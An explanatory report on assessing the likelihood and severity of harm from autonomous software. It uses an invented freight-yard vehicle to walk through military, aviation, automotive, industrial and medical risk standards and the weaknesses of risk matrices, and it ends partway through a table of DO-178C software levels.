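# Likelihood and severity in the risk assessment of autonomous software actions

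## What does it mean to assess the risk of an action taken by software?

In safety engineering, risk assessment means listing the ways a system could do harm and judging how likely and how severe each harm would be. Johnson (2018) writes in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* that engineers have used likelihood and consequence to allocate limited resources for more than forty years. Standards such as IEC 61508, for industrial control systems, and the DO-178 series, for airborne software, extended the idea to programs. Both likelihood and severity are harder to judge when software has learned its responses from examples, because, as Johnson notes, an engineer then has to reason about how old training data will affect the response to a new situation.

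The example used from here on is an uncrewed vehicle that hauls trailers around a freight yard where people also work on foot. It has a forward-facing camera and a person detector, which the developer trained on labelled pictures. The vehicle brakes if the detector reports a person in its path and drives on otherwise. It can make two opposite errors, driving on when a person is in the path or braking hard when nobody is there, which may throw off the load or cause the vehicle behind to hit it. Setting the detector to report a person on weaker evidence makes the first error less common and the second more common. The vehicle and all the numbers attached to it are invented.

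### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing harm, and a *mishap* is the harmful event, which other standards call an accident. When the yard vehicle rolls towards a worker whom the detector has missed, the situation is a hazard, and a mishap occurs if the vehicle hits the worker. Many hazards pass without a mishap, for example when the worker looks up and steps aside.

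*Severity* is the size of the consequences a mishap could have, in deaths, injuries, damage or money. The same missed detection may lead to a dented trailer or a crushed foot, and these outcomes differ only in severity. *Probability*, in the same standard, is the likelihood of a mishap, and *risk* combines the two, usually in a grid called a risk matrix.

A probability means little without an *exposure unit*, the quantity over which it is measured. The Department of Defense offers several, such as the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. One mishap per thousand miles and one per thousand years are very different claims about a vehicle. The unit is easy to leave out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an informal illustration in which a language model produces biased text, and rates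 the likelihood as "Occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. The illustration does not specify whether this is per completion, per user or per year, and each reading would imply a very different frequency of biased text.

A *barrier* is a device, monitor or person that can stop a hazardous action from becoming a mishap. The yard vehicle might have a short-range laser scanner that cuts the drive when anything comes close, and a supervisor might have a radio stop button. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once all the chosen protective measures are in place. In this example, it might be the risk of hitting a worker who steps out too close for the scanner to help. The previous edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), defines the term, but the 2012 edition defines initial, target and event risk instead. Engineers still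 use the term, and it remains useful because somebody has to accept the residual risk before a hazard can be closed.

*Certification* is an authority's formal statement that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, it certifies software only for its role in a specific function of a specific aircraft. Under that approach, an authority would certify the whole yard vehicle, including its person detector, for use in a certain kind of yard, rather than certify the detector separately.

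Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards lie in the environment, so it makes sense to discuss a mechanism's safety only together with the surroundings it works in. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home. It may be physically the same machine as one on a factory floor, but the two have different hazards and need different protection.

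### From situation to harm

McDermid and colleagues treat an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. In their example, a barometer senses air pressure, and software calculates altitude from it, correcting for temperature and weather. The system then decides how to move and does so, which changes what the sensors pick up next.

In the yard, the chain from a situation to an injury might run like this:

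1. A worker steps out from between two trailers. This is the situation.
2. The camera records the worker, and the detector's output is "no person".
3. The vehicle holds its speed. This is the physical action.
4. The vehicle is now closing on somebody for whom it will not brake. This is the hazard.
5. The scanner trips too late, the supervisor is looking at another screen, and the worker does not jump clear.
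6. The vehicle strikes the worker.

In Step 3 the vehicle holds its speed, which it does routinely and which is nearly always the right thing to do. A *hazardous action* is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard in the circumstances in which it occurs, so nobody can list the hazardous actions from the software alone. Step 5 is also easy to forget. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for the perception software of automated cars, traces harm to a combination of a driving scenario, a hazardous behaviour by the car, and particular reactions by other road users. Its example is a car that begins a turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close. The software may have missed the oncoming vehicle or misjudged its position or speed.

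The same work ties the hazardous behaviour to a *sequence* of misperceptions over successive camera frames. If the detector misses a worker in one frame and finds them again in the next, the vehicle's motion may not change at all. Twenty misses in a row at short range are more likely to affect it. A per-frame error rate therefore omits what a safety engineer most wants to know, which is how the misses cluster.

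The likelihood of harm depends on every step in the chain: how often workers step out, how often the detector misses them, and how often the barriers fail. Severity describes the harm at the last step, though earlier steps affect it. The same detection error may do far more damage when the vehicle is loaded and moving at full speed than when it is moving at walking pace.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

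Because the chain has several links, "the probability of the action" can stand for at least three quantities.

| Quantity | Driving on | Braking hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | How often the vehicle drives on, whoever is or isn't there | How often it brakes hard, for whatever reason |
| Probability that the action is wrong in its situation | How often it drives on with a person in the path | How often it brakes hard with the path clear |
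| Probability of harm | How often it drives on and hits somebody | How often a needless stop hurts somebody or breaks something |

The top row is the easiest to measure because the vehicle's own log records it, but it has little bearing on safety. For the middle row, an engineer also needs to know whether a person was actually in the path, which the log cannot show when the detector is the only source of evidence. The bottom row also depends on the barriers and on how people nearby react. The Department of Defense uses "probability" to mean this last quantity. Khlaaf, in slightly different wording, refers to the probability of the hazard becoming reality. With good barriers, hazards can arise often but rarely lead to mishaps, so an assessor who reads one definition and fills in a form based on the other may get the probability badly wrong.

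A detector's test score is none of the three. If a developer reports that the detector misses one person in a hundred, that figure applies only to pictures with a person in them and doesn't measure how often a person gets in the way. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the learned component's error probability contributes to the probability that a safety function fails, and affects the probability of the hazard and the risk only through that contribution. The calculation also has to include the possibility that the computer running the component fails.

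The same vehicle could thus pose different risks in two yards, if one has a fence that keeps pedestrians off the vehicle lane and the other has a whole shift of workers crossing the lane at six o'clock. McDermid and colleagues mention London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous railway with a good safety record, where physical controls keep people away from the tracks and a signalling system governs the trains. Much of the railway's safety comes from its surroundings, which make dangerous situations rare.

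### How software does harm with nothing broken

A *learned component* is a part of the software that gets its behaviour from data, by machine learning, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The developer exposes the program to examples of the task and, as McDermid and colleagues note, never defines the objective directly. For the yard vehicle, the developer supplies many thousands of pictures, some with people marked in them, instead of writing down what a person looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the detector until its answers mostly agree with the marks. If hardly any of those pictures show a man crouching in a dark raincoat, the detector may miss such a man every time, even when the lens is clean, the computer is working properly and the code has no mistakes.

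Engineers used to assure safety-critical electronics by considering malfunctions, which they traced mostly to random hardware failures or to design faults such as software bugs, according to *Safe AI* (2022). A *random failure* comes from wear, radiation or breakage. It can happen at any time in a part's life, but failures across many parts follow a probability distribution, so a manufacturer can measure their rate. A *systematic fault* is a fault of specification or design that appears whenever its triggering conditions occur. An identical replacement part would have the same fault, so someone has to change the design. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers both random failures and systematic faults in hardware but only systematic faults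 in software, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

Requirements can contain systematic faults before any code exists. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its specification. They trace the failures to an earlier step, where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. They call the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX an "egregious" case, in which flight-control software called MCAS acted on data from a faulty sensor. Nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and the hazards of that one sensor failing.

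The man in the raincoat fits neither description well. For road vehicles, he falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers only hazards from "functional insufficiencies" and leaves faults to ISO 26262. An insufficiency may be in the specification or in performance. Khlaaf gives an example of an incomplete specification, in which an automated car is required to get into the proper lane before a turn. That requirement doesn't stop the car from cutting across another driver, so she adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car with only the first requirement could cause a crash while meeting its specification.

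Performance is the harder part for learned components. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) starts from the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. A camera records a grid of pixel values, and "pedestrian" is not a property of any of them. People understand what the system is meant to do, but no one can write it out in full.

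Sensors can have all three kinds of problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a light detector's loss of sensitivity as a random hardware failure and a firmware crash as a systematic fault. Mist that scatters the beam exposes a performance limit in a sensor that is working as built. The categories can overlap. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both a breakage and an environmental effect, and calibration that drifts with age may fall under either standard.

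Not everyone sees a need for the extra class. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) argues that IEC 61508 generally assumes software faults to be systematic, so all faults of a learned medical system would be systematic too, with a biased dataset equivalent to a bug. It acknowledges that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. The argument has some merit, because once training has stopped, the same image normally gets the same answer, and a detector that missed the man in the raincoat on Monday misses him again on Tuesday. But a programmer who finds a race condition can identify its trigger and remove it, while nobody can list everything that would make the detector miss a person. The misses look random to the yard office because of which situations turn up, and almost none of that randomness comes from the detector.

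The classification matters in practice because a team that looks only for faults will approve a fault-free detector even if it can contribute to a hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a component requiring only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 can still contribute to a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Protective measures also introduce hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a fire suppression system added to an electronics bay, whose own failure then needs analysis. The yard vehicle's emergency brake needs the same analysis.

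### Who does the work

The developer, who may be a contractor or a government team, builds the vehicle and trains the detector. The developer needs the assessment to provide a list of hazards early enough to design some of them out, and a testable requirement for the detector that specifies which people it must detect, at what distance and in what light.

The safety engineer identifies the hazards, estimates their risks and checks that the measures against them work. To do this, the engineer needs the detector's errors broken down by situation, which only the developer can supply, and the frequency of those situations, which only the people who run the yard know. McDermid and colleagues see a gap between the safety community and ordinary machine-learning practice. It tends to appear in this exchange of information, because developers commonly supply an average score over a test set, which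 is of very little use to the engineer.

A certifier judges the finished system against the rules of its field and needs evidence specific to that system and its use. In 2000, the Department of Defense listed some of the approvals that draw on hazard analyses, including civil airworthiness certification, munitions certification, flight readiness reviews and nuclear licensing.

Finally, the risk-accepting authority is the official who may decide that the residual risk is worth taking. In US defence programmes, this official must accept the known risks before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. For the two highest risk levels, High and Serious, a user representative must formally concur beforehand. The Department of Defense also requires the government to record the system configuration behind the decision and keep that record for the life of the system. The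 authority often cannot check the safety engineer's risk estimate, and so needs to know what could still happen, to whom and how often, and how much of the estimate rests on measurement and how much on the engineer's judgement.

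## How do likelihood and severity combine into a risk level?

Most safety standards use a lookup table to turn severity and likelihood into a decision. The engineer assigns the mishap a severity class and a probability class, then reads off the label for that pair. Standards differ in which probability they use and in what people do with the label. MIL-STD-882E has the simplest version.

### The military method

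The Department of Defense divides mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap belongs to the most severe category for which it meets at least one criterion.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental harm | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
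| 3 Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A collision between the yard vehicle and a worker could kill the worker, so it is Catastrophic. A needless hard stop that ruins $200,000 worth of goods is Marginal. The top category has no upper limit, so it includes both one death and two hundred deaths. Some of the boundaries between the lower categories look odd. For example, a worker who spends a month in hospital and recovers fully counts only as Marginal, unless the costs reach $1 million, because Critical requires a permanent disability or three people in hospital.

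Probability has six levels. The descriptions below apply to a single item, and the standard has a parallel set for a fleet. The numbers are examples from the standard's Appendix A, which isn't mandatory.

| Level | Description for one item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times in its life | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
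| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Under 0.000001 |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data to verbal judgement, and a programme must record any numerical definitions it uses. The programme also has to choose its exposure unit carefully, because the verbal definitions and example probabilities don't fit every unit. A Probable mishap is defined as one that will occur several times in the life of an item, yet its example probability is below one in ten, so the probability can't refer to the item's whole life. Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify it, so giving the yard workers bright jackets would not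 move a collision to F.

The two classes meet in this grid:

| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
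| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

The code 1D combines severity category 1 with probability level D and has the label Serious. Suppose the developer estimates that one yard vehicle has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting a worker in a year of service. That chance is between one in a million and one in a thousand, which is level D (Remote), so the code is 1D. The needless stop, at 1 in 20 per year, is 3B, which is also Serious. The label helps a programme decide which hazards to work on first and how senior the official who accepts the risk must be.

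Changing the exposure unit can change the label even when each vehicle is as dangerous as before. If an operator runs 500 of these vehicles and assesses the fleet as a whole, the chance of at least one collision in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁵⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, assuming collisions are independent between vehicles. That falls in the Probable category, so the code becomes 1B and the label becomes High.

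A programme may use its own definitions or grid if it derives them from the standard's tables and gets formal approval. The tables here date from 2012. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the same standard with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link these changes to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm and report that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would need approval from the Defense Standardization Council.

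### Aircraft, cars, factories and medical devices

In civil aviation, the severity of a failure condition determines the highest probability allowed for it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these limits for transport aircraft as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
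| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

Applicants use the limits to show that a design complies with the airworthiness rules, though they don't need to calculate a figure for minor conditions. They must also show that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA won't accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

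The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a total limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says explicitly that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

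The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current guidance, took effect on 26 September 2024 and tightened the treatment of latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the component it protects may fail no more than about once per million flight hours, which keeps the combined probability to about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

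Aviation and military schemes use some of the same severity labels for different outcomes. The FAA classifies a failure that kills one passenger as Hazardous, while the Department of Defense classifies it as Catastrophic. The schemes also use different units for probability, which can change the risk level. A failure condition that is catastrophic in both schemes and only just meets the aviation limit has a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, which is 1E and Medium on the military example numbers. Over an assumed airframe life of 50,000 flight hours, its probability is 5 in 100,000, which is 1D and Serious.

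For road vehicles, ISO 26262 leaves the probability of a malfunction out of the rating. The engineer assumes that the malfunction happens and rates the situation around it:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is. As a guide, E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%.
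- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm. C3 covers cases where fewer than nine in ten would manage it.

A table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the classes is zero, adding their numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. For the yard vehicle, failing to detect a worker would rate S3. If people are in the lane for more than a tenth of the operating time, exposure is E4, and if they have little chance of getting clear, controllability is C3. Together these ratings give ASIL D. A fence that reduced exposure to E2 would lower the level to ASIL B.

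The developer uses the ASIL to decide how strict the design work, analysis and testing must be. ASIL D also has a hardware target of less than one random failure that defeats a safety goal per 100 million hours. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, see no direct alignment between these levels and the military ones. They still propose using the ISO measures for military electronics, because MIL-STD-882 has little detail on how a developer should handle a risk at a given level.

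IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, rates the protective function. The engineer compares the risk without that function to the risk the site can tolerate, and the ratio determines how reliable the function has to be. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL).

| SIL | Probability of failing when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
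|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the yard vehicle would hit somebody once in ten years without its laser scanner, and the tolerable rate is one collision in 5,000 years. The scanner may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. The SIL becomes part of the scanner's specification and governs both its hardware failure rate and the methods its designers must use.

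Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, which splits the probability of harm into two factors. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm, so the probability of harm is P₁ × P₂. In the yard, P₁ is the chance that the vehicle drives toward a worker it hasn't detected, say 0.2 per year. If the worker jumps clear half the time and the scanner fails once in 500, independently of each other, P₂ is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. The product is 0.0002, the same 1 in 5,000 as before.

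Separating P₁ from P₂ makes it easier to see which one a safety measure lowers. A better detector lowers P₁, and a more reliable scanner lowers P₂. The manufacturer then compares the risk with acceptance criteria it must set itself, since ISO 14971 doesn't prescribe any.

### Where the matrix misleads

In the military example numbers, the Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. A catastrophic mishap with a probability of 9 in 10,000 is about 800 times as likely as one with a probability of 1.1 in a million, but both are rated 1D and Serious. A team could cut the yard vehicle's collision probability a hundredfold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000, and still report a 1D hazard, while a reduction from 1.1 in a million to 0.9 in a million would move the hazard from Serious to Medium.

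Labels also can't be added, and an assessor can lower them just by splitting a hazard into smaller ones. Suppose an assessor lists 20 independent ways in which the vehicle could kill someone, each with a probability of 9 in 10,000 per year and each labeled Serious. The chance that at least one happens is about 1.8% per year, so a single hazard covering all 20 would have been 1B and High.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who named 882C, an earlier edition of the military standard, among those that had encouraged their spread. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that the smaller of two risks can get the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example, which involves fuel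 leaks and 882C. The 2012 tables allow the same thing:

| | Loss | Probability | Code and label | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard X | $10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1D, Serious | $10 |
| Hazard Y | $9 million | 9 in 10,000 | 2D, Medium | $8,100 |

A programme that worked through its hazards by label would deal with X first, although Y costs 810 times as much on average.

Reversals do the most damage when severe mishaps are rare and mild ones are frequent, a common pattern in safety work. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through the proofs, explains that ranking hazards at random can then work better than using the matrix. A four-cell grid shows how. Severity and probability each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is cut at 0.5. A hazard is Low if it falls below the cut on both scales, Medium if it is above the cut on one, and High if it is above the cut on both.

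Suppose that severity and probability add up to 0.75 for every hazard at a site. A hazard with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 is rated Low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and probability 0.05 is rated Medium, but its product is only 0.035. Every Low hazard at the site has a product above 0.125, and every Medium hazard has one below it. The matrix therefore puts every pair of Low and Medium hazards in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

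Real hazards don't follow such a neat pattern, and the military grid is better built than this one. Its dollar limits rise tenfold from one severity category to the next, and its B and C probability levels each span a factor of ten, so hazards with similar expected losses tend to lie along a diagonal and often share a label. For example, codes 2C and 3B both cover expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000, and both are Serious. The Remote level spans a factor of a thousand, which breaks this pattern and makes reversals much larger.

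Some organisations multiply the class numbers, which adds a further problem. A review of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices found that rankings can depend on whether the numbering runs up or down, according to a summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. For example, on five-class scales, one hazard might have the worst severity and lowest probability, while another is in the middle on both. If 5 is the worst class, they score 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the second ranks as the greater risk. If 1 is the worst class, the scores are the same (1 × 5 and 3 × 3), but low scores now mean high risk, so the first ranks as the greater risk. MIL-STD-882E avoids this by using letters for probability and looking up the risk level for each pair of classes in a table.

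Defenders of risk matrices tend to accept these faults but value matrices for other reasons. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu used public-health data about tainted blood to test the warning that matrices can be worse than random, and they still accept that a matrix can help people separate high risks from low ones in a discussion.

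Another argument for qualitative rankings is that decision-makers are more likely to use them in a crisis because they are simple and transparent and need less data. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* considers this argument but still advises against such rankings, partly because they can hide very large differences between risks.

The defence is reasonable for a first sorting of hazards, when the team has little more than rough guesses. It is much weaker when the label determines who may accept a risk, as it does in US military programmes. Writing the estimate next to the code is an easy improvement. An official who reads "1D, 1 in 5,000 per vehicle per year" can still tell that risk from one of 1 in 500,000.

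### Adding up expected losses

The obvious alternative is to multiply each hazard's probability by its loss and add the results:

Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

When risks are summed, any improvement lowers the total, and splitting a hazard into smaller ones barely changes it. *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* (Hegna, 2019) argues for a common numerical measure of this general kind. Hegna, a retired safety engineer who calls his memoir "non-scholarly advocacy", objects that the military standard provides no way to compare hardware hazards with software hazards. He would describe both by how often mishaps occur and how severe they are.

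In the yard, if a collision counts as a $10 million loss, collisions cost 0.0002 × $10 million = $2,000 per vehicle per year, and needless stops cost 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. Suppose making the detector less sensitive to people would double the collisions and halve the needless stops. The total would fall from $12,000 to $9,000, so the developer should make the change if expected loss is the only consideration.

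Many safety engineers would refuse the change because it puts workers' lives at greater risk to prevent damage to goods, and those workers don't receive the savings. The figures are also not equally reliable. A yard can count needless stops within months, but a collision probability of 1 in 5,000 per year is mostly calculation. If the true figure were 1 in 500, collisions would already cost $20,000 a year and the change would raise the total from $30,000 to $45,000.

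An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. In Hegna's model, a compound Poisson process, mishaps arrive independently at a rate of λ per year and each causes a loss X. The average yearly loss is λ × E[X] and the variance is λ × E[X²], where E means the average. A hundred losses of $10,000 a year and one loss of $10 million every ten years both average $1 million a year. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is $100,000 for the small losses and about $3.2 million for the large one. The large loss might put a company out of business even if it could budget for the small ones.

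The standards already treat large harms somewhat more strictly than their expected losses alone would justify. Codes 2B and 3A in the military grid cover the same range of expected losses, $10,000 to $1 million, but 2B is rated High and 3A only Serious. In aviation, a failure that kills two passengers has to be about a hundred times rarer than one that kills a single passenger.

However, people who refuse to put a price on harm still make this trade-off when they choose a detector setting, because each setting determines both the rate of collisions and the rate of needless stops. The military categories also imply a rough price, since a death and a $10 million loss both count as Catastrophic.

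One compromise is to cap the probability of the worst mishaps, then choose the design with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the cap. If the cap on collisions were 1 in 5,000 per year, the developer could not choose the cheaper detector setting, but could still use expected loss to choose between two scanners that both meet the cap.

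## Why do standards avoid giving software a failure probability?

The yard vehicle's expected losses depended on how often its detector misses a worker, which is a software failure probability. In section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense warns that an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". It considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says it cannot be based on historical data. Developers generally write software for one application, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

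In the hardware method, an engineer analyses the system part by part, using published standards for predicting reliability, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. A relay that has failed at a known rate in thousands of other machines will probably fail at a similar rate in this one. The yard vehicle's control program may exist nowhere else, has no parts with published failure rates and doesn't wear out.

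### Does a deterministic program have a failure rate?

Software can have a meaningful failure probability even though a faulty program, given the same input and internal state, either fails every time or works every time. The uncertainty comes from the inputs, which nobody controls. The Department of Defense claims only that the probability is hard to determine.

Suppose the yard vehicle's computer writes to its log once a second, which takes 10 milliseconds, and a programming error makes it ignore the radio stop button during that time. The fault is entirely systematic. The supervisor, though, presses the button at arbitrary moments, so about 1% of presses fail. In general:

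P(failure on one demand) = sum of P(x) over every input x on which the program fails

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, where x includes anything else that affects the result, such as the state of the log. The program determines which inputs cause a failure, but how often those inputs occur depends on how people use the system. If a second yard triggered the stop from a timer synchronized with the log, the same program could fail on every demand or on none.

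The practical objections are much stronger. To calculate the sum, an engineer would have to know which inputs fail, and would normally repair the fault once they knew. The engineer could instead count failures in realistic tests, but showing that severe mishaps are rare enough may take an impossibly long test. A new version of the program may also fail on different inputs, which makes the old count unreliable.

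Backups cause another problem. If two relays each fail once in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, both fail together about once in a million. But two computers that run the same faulty program on the same inputs always fail together. If that program also fails once in 1,000 demands, an engineer who multiplied the two computers' failure probabilities would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of 1,000.

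These are good reasons to distrust a failure probability calculated for software as if it were a relay. They are much weaker when a component fails often enough for testers to count the failures, as a person detector may well do.

### Control categories and the criticality index

The Department of Defense replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware. The safety engineer lists the system's functions and picks out those that could contribute to a mishap. Each of those gets a severity category, as before, and a *software control category*.

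| Control category | Authority of the software | Possible example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene | The detector alone decides whether to brake |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The detector decides, but a laser scanner can cut the drive |
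| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition | The vehicle moves only if two independent scanners also find the path clear |
| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap | The detector produces a weekly map of where people walk |
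| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | A program counts trailers for invoices |

The standard also allows category 3 for software that supplies information for critical decisions, if several independent mechanisms protect against each hazard. The engineer then looks up the *software criticality index*, or SwCI, in a second grid.

| Severity | 1 Autonomous | 2 Semi-autonomous | 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 4 Influential | 5 No safety impact |
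|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigor*, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks:

- SwCI 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.
- SwCI 2 requires the same work except for the code analysis.
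- SwCI 3 requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing.
- SwCI 4 requires only safety-specific testing.
- SwCI 5 requires no safety-specific work once a safety engineer has confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety.

The yard vehicle's detector could contribute to a death, so its severity is Catastrophic. It is in category 2 because a scanner can intervene. Together, these ratings give it an index of 1. Without the scanner it would be in category 1, but the index would be the same. For a Catastrophic mishap, then, adding one independent safety mechanism doesn't reduce the software work, even though it may prevent most collisions.

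The Department of Defense states that this grid "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks very like the risk matrix. The index doesn't depend on likelihood, so a detector that misses one worker in ten gets the same index as one that misses one in 10,000 if they do the same job in the same vehicle. An index of 1 means that the programme should spend more effort on analysing and testing the software, not that the design is unacceptable.

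After the tasks are done, the team uses the results as evidence of how much the software contributes to the risk of a mishap. A programme that skips tasks must record a risk level tied to the index. An optional appendix gives example criteria for assessing the risk from software defects. Most of them depend on how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent the defect from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

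Counting barriers avoids the need for a software failure probability, but it treats a good barrier and a poor one as equal. By the earlier figure, the vehicle drives toward a worker it hasn't detected 0.2 times a year. If the only barrier left is a scanner that fails once in 500 times, there will be about 0.0004 collisions a year, ignoring workers who jump clear. If it is a supervisor who reacts too late half the time, there will be about 0.1, which is 250 times as many. Both cases are rated Serious because each has one barrier left.

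### Aircraft and medical software

Aviation authorities set numerical limits for failure conditions, but they don't ask for a failure rate for the software. Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, from the US industry body RTCA, which has five software levels. The software's level depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Number of objectives | How much of the code the tests must cover |
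|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and every condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

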